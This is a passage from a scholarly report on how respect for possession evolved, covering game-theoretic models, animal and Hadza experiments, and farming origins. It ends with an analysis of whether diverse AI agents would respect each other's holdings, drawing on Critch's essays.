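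Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, models the endowment effect as respect for property where no legal institution enforces it, which this report calls ownership. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property*, he asks why no other sparrows try to evict the pair that built a nest in his garden. The nest is as useful to other sparrows as to the builders, and equally strong rivals would have an even chance of winning it. He answers that animals, like people, value a thing more highly when they hold it.

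Gintis based his model loosely on the Hawk–Dove–Bourgeois game and the war of attrition. In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2, C = 4 and even fights, attachment rules out the reverse convention once owners value the resource more than twice as much as intruders do. In the later Cornell mug markets, selling prices were about 2.3 times buying prices, which exceeds that threshold, but mug prices are weak evidence of how hard anyone would fight for a territory.

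Loss aversion differs from attachment to possessions because it also applies to injuries. An owner who gives way loses the resource for certain, and one who fights risks both the resource and an injury. If every loss counts double, the owner's better choice stays the same, so the owner is no readier to fight. But an intruder compares a possible gain with a possible injury, and becomes more cautious. If V is 3 and C is 2, an intruder who weighs gains and losses equally expects 0.5 from attacking an owner who will fight, while a loss-averse intruder values the attack at −0.5 and stays away. Loss aversion can therefore protect owners by restraining intruders, whereas attachment protects them by making them bolder. The mug experiments cannot distinguish the two because nobody risked an injury.

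A harder problem is that an injury reduces an owner's number of offspring no matter how attached the owner feels. As long as most intruders attack, selection therefore removes attached owners, just as it removes fighters in the theft game. Attachment would make an owner's threat to fight credible, but that does not explain how attachment became common.

### Bargaining and production

In *Learning to Like What You Have*, Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2005) argue that evolution favours some degree of endowment effect because people who are reluctant to sell get better prices when they trade.

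An invented example shows how overvaluing a possession can benefit its owner, up to a point. An object is worth 4 to its owner, and she meets buyers whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 10. She sells when a buyer's valuation exceeds what the object feels worth to her, at a price halfway between the two. If it feels worth 4, she gains 0.9 per meeting on average. If it feels worth 6, she sells less often but at higher prices, and gains 1.2. If it feels worth 8, she loses enough sales that her gain falls back to 0.9. Selection would favour moderate attachment if buyers can recognise it.

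This explanation assumes that the buyer won't just take the object. It could explain why attachment became stronger among people who already respected possession, but not why they began to respect it. Carmichael and MacLeod (1998), in *Fair Territory*, also find that an endowment effect evolves in bargaining. In their model, private property may emerge spontaneously if people do not know how much others have.

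Eswaran and Neary start from conflict instead of trade. In their model, no third party enforces ownership, and how much people value a thing evolves separately for each role. At the evolutionarily stable equilibrium, someone who possessed a resource first, or produced it, values it more than the person trying to take it. This gives people more reason to produce, which bears directly on the puzzle of the sparrows' nest. The model also fits the Rome experiment, where possessors who had earned their tokens defended them more often than those who had received them as a gift. The students may, however, have been following a norm they had learned.

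### Baboons, children and apes

Gintis's evidence is more about respect for possession than about how much owners value what they have. He counts Nick Davies's butterflies as a case, but later work has offered other reasons why residents win. A better example is a 1985 experiment by Sigg and Falett with hamadryas baboons. They gave a can of food to a low-ranking animal, and after five minutes let in a dominant one that had been watching from the next cage. Dominant males never took the can from other males within the half-hour limit, which simple dominance would not predict. They took it from females two thirds of the time, and dominant females took it from lower-ranking females half the time. The experiment does not show, however, that holders valued the can more because they had it.

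Gintis also draws on a 1982 study by Bakeman and Brownlee, who watched children in a day-care centre try to take objects from each other. The children were 11 toddlers aged one to two and 13 preschoolers aged about three and a half. In both groups, a child was more likely to succeed if they were dominant or had played with the object within the previous minute. Toddlers' resistance depended mainly on dominance, and preschoolers' mainly on whether the other child had just had the object.

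Bakeman and Brownlee suggest that toddlers use possession to justify their own claims, and that preschoolers also accept it as a justification for other children's claims. Adults could have taught them this in the two years between. The children's rule also differs from Bourgeois. They often deferred to the child who had held the toy before, much as Hume thought that stolen goods should go back to their owner, whereas Bourgeois would favour the child holding it now.

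Exchange experiments with apes come closer to testing valuation. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) calls the results for non-human primates mixed. In 2007, Sarah Brosnan and colleagues reported that chimpanzees showed an endowment effect with food but the opposite effect with toys. In 2011, Kanngiesser and colleagues found the effect for food in great apes other than orangutans, but no effect for tools. Brosnan's group reported in 2012 that chimpanzees did show the effect with tools, but only when they could use them immediately to get food.

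Jones and Brosnan (2008), in *Law, Biology, and Property*, argue that an evolutionary theory may explain some of this variation. The apes held on most consistently to things that mattered for feeding, which supports their argument. But the experiments tested how apes respond to an offered trade, not to a threat of theft, so an ape that kept its food may just have distrusted the exchange. Vanderbilt University (2012), in a news release on the later chimpanzee study, relates the effect to reducing the risk of loss under uncertainty. Avoiding that risk could make an animal wary of trading without making it more willing to fight.

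### The Hadza

Apicella and colleagues tested the effect in people who live more like early humans. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt and gather, move camp every four to six weeks, and share food almost equally. Some live near the village of Mangola, where safari companies bring tourists. In 1995 about one carload came each week in high season, and by 2010 it was 10 to 20. The Hadza there sell bows and arrows and buy goods in the village. Others live in places that take days to reach, and they rarely see visitors.

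Ninety-one adults from eight camps took part. Each received a packet of biscuits and could swap it for a different packet, then had the same choice with a lighter. Because people received items at random, about half should have preferred the other item, whatever their tastes. People in the isolated camps swapped 53% of the time. Those near Mangola swapped only 25% of the time, so only they showed the endowment effect.

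Migration could explain this only if nearly everyone who was attached to possessions had moved towards Mangola. That is unlikely, because only 3.8% of the social ties among people in five of the camps crossed the lake that separates the two areas. If unfamiliarity with the goods made people readier to swap, swapping should have increased with distance from the village within each area, but it did not.

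The comparison covers only a handful of camps, and the difference was only marginally significant after the researchers controlled for distance. They also warn against attributing the change to markets alone, because the Hadza near Mangola had encountered new goods, paid work and foreign visitors together.

### Rival explanations

Plott and Zeiler argued in 2007 that experimental procedure produces much of the endowment effect. People may take a gift as a hint that it is the better item, and keeping an item they already hold takes less effort than trading it. Apicella and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which both items lay on the ground, a coin toss assigned one of them, and participants touched neither until they had decided. The difference between the two areas was 21 percentage points in this version and about 32 in the ordinary one. Procedure may add to the effect, but it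 does not explain the difference between the areas, although the 21-point difference was only marginally significant.

Trading experience is another possible explanation. John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports cards showed no endowment effect, and suggested that people can unlearn it. The isolated Hadza, who had hardly any experience of markets, did not show it either. No simple rule that markets create attachment or remove it can explain both results. Weaver and Frederick's 2012 proposal that people refuse to trade on terms worse than a price they have in mind might explain both. Somebody who has never dealt in prices would have no such price in mind, and a professional may care only about resale. But the proposal does not easily explain reluctance to swap one packet of biscuits for another, because nobody mentions a price.

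The Hadza result is strong evidence against a fixed human tendency to overvalue whatever one holds, but weaker evidence against an evolved capacity that appears only in some conditions. Apicella and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the result with the primate studies. Laboratory primates learn to exchange tokens, and this training may bring out the effect in them, as contact with outsiders did in the Hadza near Mangola. Alternatively, the trait may be ancient, and hunter-gatherer customs may suppress it.

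Either version weakens the claim that attachment gave rise to human ownership. If early humans lived like the isolated Hadza, the trait would have been inactive in the conditions where it supposedly produced ownership. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had used a bow that its owner had made, because Eswaran and Neary's theory concerns things people produced or found first, and the participants had neither produced nor found the biscuits. The Hadza also own knives, bows and animal skins, and may be attached to those.

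A final explanation, which Ericson and Fuster tested in 2011, is that people become attached to what they expect to keep. This fits the Hadza results well. A Hadza person with two knives can expect someone with none to demand one, so having something today is little assurance of having it tomorrow. Apicella and colleagues worded both versions of their test to keep expectations equal, but they could not remove habits formed over a lifetime. On this account, attachment results from respect for possession, because people expect to keep things only where others let them. If the rule were instead that owners give way, they would expect to lose what they hold and would never become attached to it. Attachment could then make an existing convention harder to overturn, but it could not explain why the convention favoured owners in the first place.

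## Farming, storage and private property in prehistory

Like many other present-day foragers (people who hunt and gather), the Hadza share food almost equally. According to *The economics of early inequality*, nearly all humans lived in small mobile bands of foragers 15,000 years ago, and these bands probably shared food in much the same way. Farming began in southwest Asia about 11,500 years ago, and archaeologists associate it with private storage and family garden plots. The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi have used the Bourgeois strategy to explain why farming and private possession appeared together. In their models, possession has to replace a stable custom of sharing, whereas in most of the biologists' models it replaces fighting.

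### Why anyone took up farming

Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, argue that farming probably did not produce more food for less work at first, although that would be the obvious explanation for its adoption. Bowles had compared 15 crops, grown with simple methods, with the wild foods of five foraging populations. An hour of work produced only 63% as many calories from crops as from wild foods. This evidence is indirect because the figures come from recent populations. But Bowles and Choi point out that farmers have since pushed foragers off the best land, so early foragers may have done even better.

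Farming required much less land than foraging. One hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply over two thirds of the calories for a family of five, while foragers used about 60 square kilometres per family. But land was plentiful, and burials suggest that the population of the Levant had been level or falling for almost 800 years before farming began.

*Spread of the cycles* attributes the change to population density instead. As a region fills up, each extra hour of foraging brings in less, while early farmers with land to spare get a steady return. At some density, farming a little therefore becomes worthwhile, even if farming is less productive on average.

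Bowles and Choi object that most groups would then have both farmed and foraged. Among 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers described, 23% got at most 15% of their food from farming, 23% got at least 85% from it, and 21% got between 35% and 65%. An even spread would put 15% of societies at each end and 30% in the middle, so the shortage in the middle is real but moderate. *Let's go fishing*, a study of mixed economies, also questions the sharp division between foragers and farmers.

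The small number of places where people independently invented farming, perhaps a dozen at most, is better evidence for an obstacle, because foragers everywhere knew how plants grow. Australians never took it up before Europeans arrived, despite good farmland and farming neighbours in New Guinea. Bowles and Choi think the obstacle was the custom of sharing.

About half a century ago, two men from the Batek, a group of foragers in Malaysia, planted rice. Others in the group harvested it and shared it with everyone, following their rule for any large quantity of food, and the two men gave up farming.

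### Sharing against possession

In the 2019 model, two people meet, each with a product worth V that they have gathered or grown. Each person belongs to one of two types:

- **Civics** share both products equally, but fight anyone with a reputation for refusing to share.
- **Bourgeois** players fight to keep their own product. They usually leave the other person's product alone, but with probability d they dispute who possesses it and fight for it.

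A dispute may be deliberate or an honest mistake. With V = 2 and C = 4, a player's average payoff over both products is:

| Player and opponent | Possession never disputed | Possession disputed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Civic with Civic | 2 | 2 |
| Bourgeois with Civic | −1 | −1.5 |
| Civic with Bourgeois | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bourgeois with Bourgeois | 2 | 0 |

Both customs are stable because a lone player of either strategy, Bourgeois or Civic, does badly in a population that plays the other. Bourgeois does better than Civic only if its share of the population exceeds [V(1 − d) + C(1 + d)]/2C, which is 75% in the first case and 88% in the second. This threshold is always above one half, so nobody gains by being among the first to claim private possession.

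Bowles and Choi call the Bourgeois outcome private property, although no court or state enforces it. This outcome makes people no richer than sharing does if they produce the same amount, and poorer if they often dispute possession. Their model leaves out the anti-Bourgeois strategy, so it can explain how possession replaced sharing but not why the convention favours possessors over newcomers.

### Why crops are easier to keep

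Farming makes private possession more important because a farmer has to save seed, tend animals or clear fields before getting anything back. Suppose a forager gathers food worth 2. A farmer harvests 2.4 but must put back 0.6 as seed, which leaves 1.8. In a population of Civics, the farmer gives away half the harvest and has 0.6 left after replacing the seed, while the forager keeps 1. Without private possession, farming is worthwhile only if its net yield exceeds that of foraging by more than the amount invested.

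In a Bourgeois population, the comparison also depends on how often people dispute possession. If they dispute half of all wild food but only a tenth of crops, the farmer averages about 1.5 from the harvest after subtracting seed and losses from fights, while the forager averages 0.5. With these invented numbers, farming becomes the better choice once Bourgeois players make up 29% of the population, even though it produces less than foraging.

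Bowles and Choi give several reasons to expect fewer disputes over crops than over wild food. A field or pen is small enough to guard and clearly belongs to somebody, whereas game and wild plants are scattered over a large area. Much of a forager's wealth also consists of skills and knowledge, which nobody can take.

Fewer disputes in turn help private possession to spread. If the chance of a dispute falls from a half to a tenth, the share of Bourgeois players needed for it to spread falls from 88% to 78%. Farming and private possession therefore make each other easier to adopt, but each is hard to adopt without the other.

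The argument depends on the assumption that crops were less disputed than wild food. A full granary is easy to guard, but it is worth robbing and can't be moved quickly. Bowles and Choi mention that later states made people grow cereals because these were easy to seize. If early farmers had faced more theft than foragers did, private possession would have given them less reason to farm.

### Chance, climate and conflict between groups

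In the 2019 model, no individual gains by being the first to depart from custom, so the transition requires enough people to depart at the same time. People depart more often when doing so lowers their payoff less. Clearer possession makes the transition more likely, because fewer people have to depart from sharing and each loses less by doing so.

Suppose that a group has ten households and each has a 30% chance of trying private possession in a given period. If people dispute half of all possessions, at least nine households must try it at once, which happens about once in 7,000 periods. If they dispute a tenth, eight are enough, which happens about once in 630 periods. But in a village of 100 households, 78 of them would practically never change at once.

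Bowles and Choi acknowledge this difficulty for settlements of around a hundred families in southwest Asia, the region with the best evidence. They suggest that villagers there may have discussed the change and made it together. That is plausible, but it would mean that the new convention came from deliberate agreement, and the model would no longer explain how it emerged without one.

Private possession is also easier to lose than to gain in this model. With a tenth of possessions disputed, three of the ten households could restore sharing by returning to it in the same period, and at the same 30% rate this would happen in most periods. Something else must have kept farmers from going back, possibly population growth. KUNC's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) reports Bowles's view that settled people had more children because raising them is easier without constant moves. Larger villages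 would make chance reversals rarer, but only if households also departed from custom less often than in this example.

In the model, climate acts through its effect on settlement. About 11,700 years ago the climate became warmer and steadier, so people had less need to move. Those who stayed near a rich source of wild food could build houses and keep stores, and it was clear who possessed them. On this account, the better climate made private possession more likely before it made farming worthwhile.

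An earlier model gave relations between groups a larger role. Bowles and Choi (2013), in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, simulated people who shared, people who also punished those refusing to share, and Bourgeois players. They concluded that the transition was unlikely, but possible because groups benefited from the new property rights once crops and animals had made possession clear. The Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, summarised the result in a news release as farming and private property depending on each other.

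In a working paper on the same transition, Bowles and Choi found that frequent conflict between groups, conformity and punishment of those who failed to punish could also keep food sharing going for a very long time. The 2019 model has only one group, so it explains the change without such conflict.

Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (*Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, 2015) re-examined Bowles and Choi's 2013 model, which had matched the archaeological dates for the start of farming when it included changes in climate. They varied the model's assumptions together, whereas Bowles and Choi had changed one at a time. The outcome was affected by how easily others could contest crops, the yields of farming and foraging, and the investment that farming required. The probability of conflict between groups had little effect. Higher productivity helped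 farming emerge but was not essential.

This supports the central claim about crops, but it tests the model's logic, not its assumptions about prehistoric life. A model can also match the dates for the wrong reason, since any process that depends on a stable climate will tend to start once the climate stabilizes.

### Whether property came before farming

In 2002, Bowles and Choi thought that farming came before private property and made it possible. In 2013 they argued that the two developed together, and in 2019 that private property usually came first. All three accounts include the idea that crops make possession clearer, so the order depends more on the archaeological evidence than on that idea.

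The 2019 model allows four courses of events, each with examples:

| Course of events | Possible examples |
|---|---|
| People try farming without lasting private possession, then give up | The Batek; settled foragers who grew wild cereals at Ohalo II 23,000 years ago |
| Private possession spreads among foragers, who later start farming | Abu Hureyra in Syria; the fishing people of Huaca Prieta in Peru |
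| Private possession spreads, but farming does not | Parts of California before European contact |
| Some private possession makes farming worthwhile, and then both spread | Çatalhöyük in Turkey |

Foragers in California had established rights over stores, fishing gear and ocean-going boats, which is good evidence that private possession doesn't require crops. The table is weaker evidence for the model as a whole, because nearly any sequence would fit one of the table's rows. Abu Hureyra and Huaca Prieta support the claim that property came first only if their inhabitants owned things privately before they farmed, and in both cases this is largely inferred from the kinds of things they had.

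Harold Demsetz argued for the opposite order in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). His main example was the fur trade among the Indigenous peoples of Labrador. Before the trade, a hunter who took a beaver left slightly fewer for everyone else, but people hunted too little for this to matter. Once furs became valuable, overhunting became a threat, and families gained from exclusive hunting territories. On the Plains, where the animals roamed over huge areas, such territories would have been much harder to maintain.

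New technology has sometimes come before new property rights, as with the horse on the Great Plains and the sweet potato in highland New Guinea, according to lecture slides on the Santa Fe Institute's *Origin of property* (2018). But Demsetz's argument explains why a group would benefit from property rights better than how the group would get them. In Bowles and Choi's game, an individual who claims exclusive possession before others accept the idea gets into fights.

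Anthropologists have another explanation, economic defendability, which doesn't depend on farming. Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith argued in *Human Territoriality* (1978) that people defend an area when its resources are dense and predictable enough to make the effort worthwhile. They contrasted the Owens Valley Paiute, who had reliable food and defended territories, with the Western Shoshone, who had scattered, unpredictable food and did not. Using a simulation, *Cultural Group Selection of Sustainable Institutions* similarly finds that stationary, defensible resources favour norms of exclusive use.

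Defendability fits the fishing villages of Peru and California well, and it brings Demsetz and the 2019 account closer together. In both accounts, property changes when what people can profitably guard changes. They differ on whether farming or rich wild resources brought that change. However, we can't predict from defendability alone who will own a resource. A Paiute territory belonged to a group, so the same concentration of food could lead to group or family ownership.

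Ownership by groups may also depend on what their neighbours do. Anderies (2015) reports that foraging societies are more likely to recognise each other's territories when more of the groups nearby do so. This resembles the need for a critical mass in Bowles and Choi's game, but with groups instead of individuals.

*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* offers another rival account, which also holds that early farming was no more productive than foraging. In this account, population growth or raids lead people to live in larger groups, where they need to cooperate but quarrel more over food. In some places, farming eases these quarrels better than foraging can. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a 2025 research collection, argues that a single cause is unlikely to explain origins as different as those in deserts, mountains and tropical forests. Bowles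 and Choi are much more confident in their own explanation for southwest Asia than for the rest of the world.

### What archaeologists can observe

For periods before writing, archaeologists have to infer ownership from where people kept things, how hard those things were to reach, and what people buried with their dead. This evidence shows possession more clearly than it shows whether others respected it. For example, a household might have hidden its grain bin because its neighbours stole, but a hidden bin is also consistent with neighbours who never did.

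Storage is older than domesticated crops. At Dhra' in Jordan, Ian Kuijt and Bill Finlayson excavated granaries more than 11,000 years old, which they dated to at least 1,000 years before domestication. The granaries held wild grain and stood between the houses, and their raised floors kept out damp and rodents.

This shows that people could invest in storage before they domesticated crops, as Bowles and Choi's account requires. But a granary between houses may have belonged to the whole settlement. If it did, storage was shared at first, and private stores may have appeared only after people started to cultivate wild cereals.

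At Çatalhöyük, about 9,000 years ago, households stored farmed food in hard-to-reach places and displayed the results of hunting in more public parts of the house. Bowles and Choi see this as a sign that people owned crops privately but still shared meat. Their model can't represent such a mixture, because each player follows one rule for all goods. If mixed rules could last, people could have taken up farming without giving up sharing in general, and the change may have been easier than it is in the model.

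The start of farming is also hard to date. Archaeologists can date domestication fairly well because it changes the plants, but people may have cultivated wild plants for centuries before that. A house with private storage may therefore be older than the first domesticated grain but younger than the first sown field.

Settlement came before farming in southwest Asia. *The economics of early inequality* dates the rise of settled foraging there to between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago. Some of these foragers, the Natufians, may have briefly cultivated cereals and then stopped. If settlement led to private possession, and private possession led to farming, the long delay between settlement and farming needs explaining. A cold, unstable climate returned from 12,900 to 11,700 years ago and could reasonably explain the delay, but it also makes it hard to tell whether property or climate was holding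 farming back.

### Land, inequality and the first states

Even if private possession came with farming, it does not seem to have soon made some families much richer than others. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, find that large differences in wealth were rare and short-lived in western Eurasia between 11,700 and 5,300 years ago. Lasting inequality appeared at least four thousand years after farming. They suggest that people actively resisted inequality until new farming methods made material wealth more valuable relative to labour, and power became concentrated in early states.

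A 2025 study, *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, measures inequality by differences in house size over the 2,000 years after farming began in several regions. It too finds that farming did not lead directly to inequality. House size is a limited measure, because families with equal houses could have owned very unequal fields or herds. Still, both studies make it unlikely that the first private stores quickly produced a class of large landowners. Families may have owned similar amounts, or sharing customs may have continued to limit what anyone could keep.

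Elites who controlled access to land came later. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) links the growth of private wealth in storable crops to a greater role for third parties in property disputes. It dates widespread punishment backed by state force to about 5,000 years ago. Farmers in southwest Asia had therefore lived without states for some 6,000 years, and those in highland New Guinea did so for more than 7,000, until colonial rule. No state could have enforced possession in these societies, but neighbours may well have punished thieves, as Civics punish people who refuse to share.

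## The argument that diverse artificial agents would respect each other's holdings

The early farmers who kept private stores without a state lived among neighbours with similar customs. Software agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, may not have similar customs, but agents from different developers may still want the same processing time, money or access to an account. According to one argument, even very different agents could each work out that they should leave other agents' possessions alone. The main source for this argument is a series of essays by the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

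### From boundaries to a shared norm

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Critch proposed boundaries as a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Cell membranes, fences, national borders and network firewalls are examples. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side, so one company shouldn't have free access to another's bank accounts. Critch thinks such norms are probably common even among civilisations that can never contact each other, because beings need boundaries to exist and function.

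Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) applies the idea to theft. Stealing, in this essay, means violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Critch imagines asking the members of a vast range of civilisations whether stealing is good or bad, when everyone knows that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. He argues as follows:

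1. Anything that makes plans and keeps resources needs some of them to stay in place, so the case for a norm against stealing is easy to make.
2. The case for a norm in favour of stealing is hard to make, because everyone would have to spend heavily on guarding everything.
3. Very different minds could notice this difference.
4. Each would expect the others to notice it, which makes "bad" the obvious answer to choose.
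5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer they would most often give.

This explains how agents might agree on an answer, but not why an intruder would retreat. To address that question, the economist David Friedman imagines two farmers without a government in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), each able to rob the other at some loss to himself. If they are about equally strong and a stream separates their farms, they will probably settle on it as the border. Either can credibly refuse to pay even a small tribute, because once he gives up that border, there is no other obvious place to stop conceding. In *A Positive Account of Rights*, Friedman compares such people to territorial animals, among which a trespasser usually retreats once it realises that the defender is committed to fight.

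Combined with the Bourgeois model, this makes a strong argument that diverse artificial agents would respect each other's holdings. Almost any agents will sometimes want the same scarce thing, lose by fighting over it, and be able to see who has it. "Leave it with the holder" is a simple rule that each agent could find independently, and once the rule is common, nobody needs to enforce it.

Critch himself makes a weaker claim. He distinguishes recognising a norm from following it, and in 2023 he strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. In the discussion below the 2026 essay, he suggests only that these norms are probably easier to align AI with than arbitrary ones.

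The argument also assumes that the agents are about equally strong, as Friedman's farmers are. One reply to *Acausal normalcy* predicts that the agents that exploit resources most aggressively will end up controlling most of them. The Hawk–Dove game gives a reason to doubt this when agents are equally strong, because a lone Hawk in a Bourgeois population does worse than everyone else. The objection is much stronger if early gains make an agent so powerful that others can no longer hurt it.

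### Telling who holds what

A software agent rarely has physical control of anything, because somebody else runs the hardware. It possesses something if it can use it and keep others out, through a password, a cryptographic key or a permission. This kind of possession can be clearer than an animal's possession of a territory. If a shared log shows which agent reserved a processor and when, both contestants can tell which is the owner and which the intruder, and the standard results apply.

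However, someone has to maintain the log. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) models a conflict in which protecting property is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who pays for it. In equilibrium, the players contribute nothing. A king who taxed them to pay for protection could end the conflict, but the Bourgeois strategy works without such a third party.

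Control is often less clear than it appears in a log. Two agents may hold valid passwords to the same account, or one may act on a permission that its user has withdrawn. Each then behaves as an owner, like the butterflies that fought hard after Nick Davies slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot. In the model of confused intruders, such mistakes can make both conventions unstable if they are common enough.

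That model sometimes favoured owners because only intruders made mistakes. Software owners could make mistakes too, since an agent that keeps no memory of earlier sessions might not recognise its own files. This would weaken the model's explanation of why owners win. It would also make Binmore and Samuelson's result more relevant, because agents that can't reliably tell whether they are owner or intruder have little reason to abandon a random mixture of Hawk and Dove.

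Critch points out that computer processes already have to respect memory allocation and locks to avoid crashes. But the operating system usually enforces memory limits, so this is an example of property rather than respect between equals. Advisory file locks are closer to the Bourgeois rule, because a program that ignores one can still write to the file. But programmers designed that rule, so its success shows that it is useful to programs, not that they would develop it without being designed to.

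### Taking a copy

An agent that copies a file leaves the original with its owner. If the file is a public map, nobody loses anything, so agents have no reason to fight over it. Freely copied data comes close to Hume's case of goods as plentiful as air.

Some data loses most of its value once others have it. Suppose a trading strategy is worth 2 to an agent that alone knows it, but 0.5 once a rival has a copy. The owner loses 1.5, and attacking the rival afterwards recovers none of it. The Bourgeois result applies less well here because it assumes that only one side can keep the thing in dispute. The theft game fits better, and so does its less favourable equilibrium, in which challengers take and owners yield. In Hinsch and Komdeur's model, however, defence that recovers nothing can still deter later thefts, provided that thieves can recognise which owners fight back.

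None of this affects contests over processing time, storage space or money, which two agents can't both use at once. Anyone arguing that agents would respect holdings in general therefore has to treat a password differently from the account it opens, because a thief only copies the password but may empty the account.

### Losing without much to lose

Bourgeois is stable only if the harm from losing a fight (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V). In a comment on the 2026 essay, Wei Dai wrote that he often terminates coding agents that have gone wrong and reclaims their resources. Another commenter replied that little is lost because the underlying model survives and text files hold the rest. If an agent's developer can restore it after a defeat, C may be very small. With V = 2 and C = 0.5, an intruder gains 0.75 on average by attacking an owner who fights back, so Hawk replaces Bourgeois.

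The population model of Kokko and colleagues shows what else may happen. In their worked case, half of all defeats were fatal. If that share changes and the other conditions stay the same, their formulas give these results:

| Share of defeats that permanently remove the loser | How often intruders challenge if owners defend | Is the reverse rule also stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% of the time | Yes |
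| 30% | 39% of the time | Yes |
| 10% | Always | Yes |
| 2% | Always | No |

Respect for owners disappears once fewer than 20% of defeats are permanent, but the opposite convention, in which owners give way to intruders, survives until the share falls to about 5%. Agents that are easy to restore may therefore fight constantly, or they may settle on the convention that owners give way. Grafen's desperado argument also becomes stronger, because an agent that loses nothing in defeat will attack even when it is unlikely to win.

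In evolutionary models, however, C measures how much a defeat reduces the spread of the behaviour that led to it, so a program's lack of fear does not imply a low C. If an agent's developer retrains it or its bank closes its account whenever it loses a fight, C may be high even though a perfect backup exists.

Copies of the same agent are a different case, because they may want exactly the same outcome. Wei Dai imagines a civilisation of agents that all serve one superintelligence. They take resources from each other freely, because asking permission would waste time, and the question of theft may never arise. One reply was that today's coding agents have no resource boundaries or rights to violate. That seems right, and the Hawk–Dove game also doesn't apply if neither side cares which of them gets the prize. The example shows that some intelligent systems might never think of a norm against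 stealing, but it doesn't show that agents with different goals would steal from each other.

In 2023, Wei Dai asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their goals into a single utility function, a numerical measure of what they want. Critch answered that a partner could exaggerate its preferences to exploit the merger, so each side would need boundaries to decide whether and how to merge. This is a good reason to expect boundaries before a merger, but it doesn't give a reason to expect them to remain afterwards.

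### Fixed roles and separate groups

The basic game makes each player the owner half the time, but an agent that manages a company's savings may always be an owner, and one that looks for spare computing time may always be an intruder. Respect for owners can still be stable, because even a permanent intruder does better by retreating than by attacking an owner who fights. Selten's theorem still holds, and the students in Santa Cruz split into a hawkish group and a dovish group when each group faced only the other. But Hume's reason for restraint no longer applies to a permanent intruder, which owns nothing and so gains nothing when others leave possessions alone.

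The argument faces a more serious difficulty when agents are trained separately. Suppose that 60% of a population plays Bourgeois, 40% plays anti-Bourgeois, and agents copy whoever does better. Bourgeois players receive an average payoff of 0.6 and the others 0.4, so respect for owners spreads. If two developers instead train their agents separately, one group may settle on Bourgeois and the other on anti-Bourgeois. Neither group has a reason to change, because each does well among its own members, but their conventions conflict when the groups meet.

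Critch's argument faces a similar problem with outsiders. A commenter suggested that a civilisation might consider it bad to steal from its own members but not from outsiders. Critch replied that theft between groups is theft at the next scale up, where groups belong to a larger system that can flourish through trade or perish through conflict. This reply works if a group's survival depends on that larger system, but it works less well for agents whose developers reward them only for success among their own kind.

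Agents might also avoid those that break the rule. A reply to *Acausal normalcy* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that anyone who tries to exploit the norms is automatically excluded from cooperation. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* describes honest poker players who leave a table that tolerates cheating, so that honest tables do better. This gives agents that can choose their trading partners a reason to respect boundaries, but two agents that need the same processor can't resolve that conflict just by choosing other partners.

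### Agents that can read each other

An agent may be able to inspect another's record or even its code. Inspection helps most by making an owner's threat to fight credible. If an owner's code commits it to fight after a theft, and it can't change that code in time, a would-be thief who reads the code has good reason to stay away. But in one version of the theft game, respect for ownership collapsed when challengers learned exactly how often each owner fought. Readable code makes no difference in a population where everyone already plays Bourgeois, because every owner behaves alike.

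Reading each other's code might also help agents with different conventions. A Bourgeois agent that recognised an anti-Bourgeois opponent could adopt the opponent's rule for that meeting and average a payoff of 1 instead of 0. But if both agents switched, they would clash again. The ability to switch also does not favour owners over intruders.

Critch thinks that civilisations without contact could still agree on a norm by reasoning about each other's reasoning. He cites Payor's lemma, a result in logic that lets such reasoning reach a conclusion in a few lines without becoming circular. The lemma would apply to any norm that met its conditions, including one that favoured intruders. It therefore helps to explain how agents could agree on a norm, but not which norm they would choose.

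### Choosing the owner's rule

In Friedman's example, two people who can't communicate see a list of numbers that includes 2, 9, 25, 69 and 100, and win a reward if they pick the same one. Mathematicians will probably choose 2, the only even prime, while most other people will choose 100. Friedman concludes that a focal point depends on how people classify their options, so violent conflict is especially likely where cultures meet. A sufficiently powerful mind might find every number unique, so none would stand out.

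Critch is more optimistic about diversity. He argues that a very broad population can agree only on simple, general ideas, which makes its most common answer easier to guess. But the members of his imagined population all receive the same question and the same two possible answers. Agents contesting a processor would first have to see the contest as a question about ownership. Wei Dai objected that other civilisations might not be trying to agree on the same questions at all. Critch answered that the common aim is part of the thought experiment, not a claim about real agents. This answers the objection, but it also makes the thought experiment weak evidence of what agents without that aim would do.

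Critch's example of a focal point is the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. A Parisian commenter thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame instead, and reported that Google's Gemini model suggested the tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. This was a single informal trial, but it suggests that which focal point even one system picks can depend on the language of the question.

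A further difficulty is that a takeover in an anti-Bourgeois population isn't stealing by Critch's definition, just as stable predation isn't. Everyone expects the newcomer to take over, so a takeover upsets nobody's expectations about control. Agents could therefore agree that stealing is bad and still follow the rule that owners give way.

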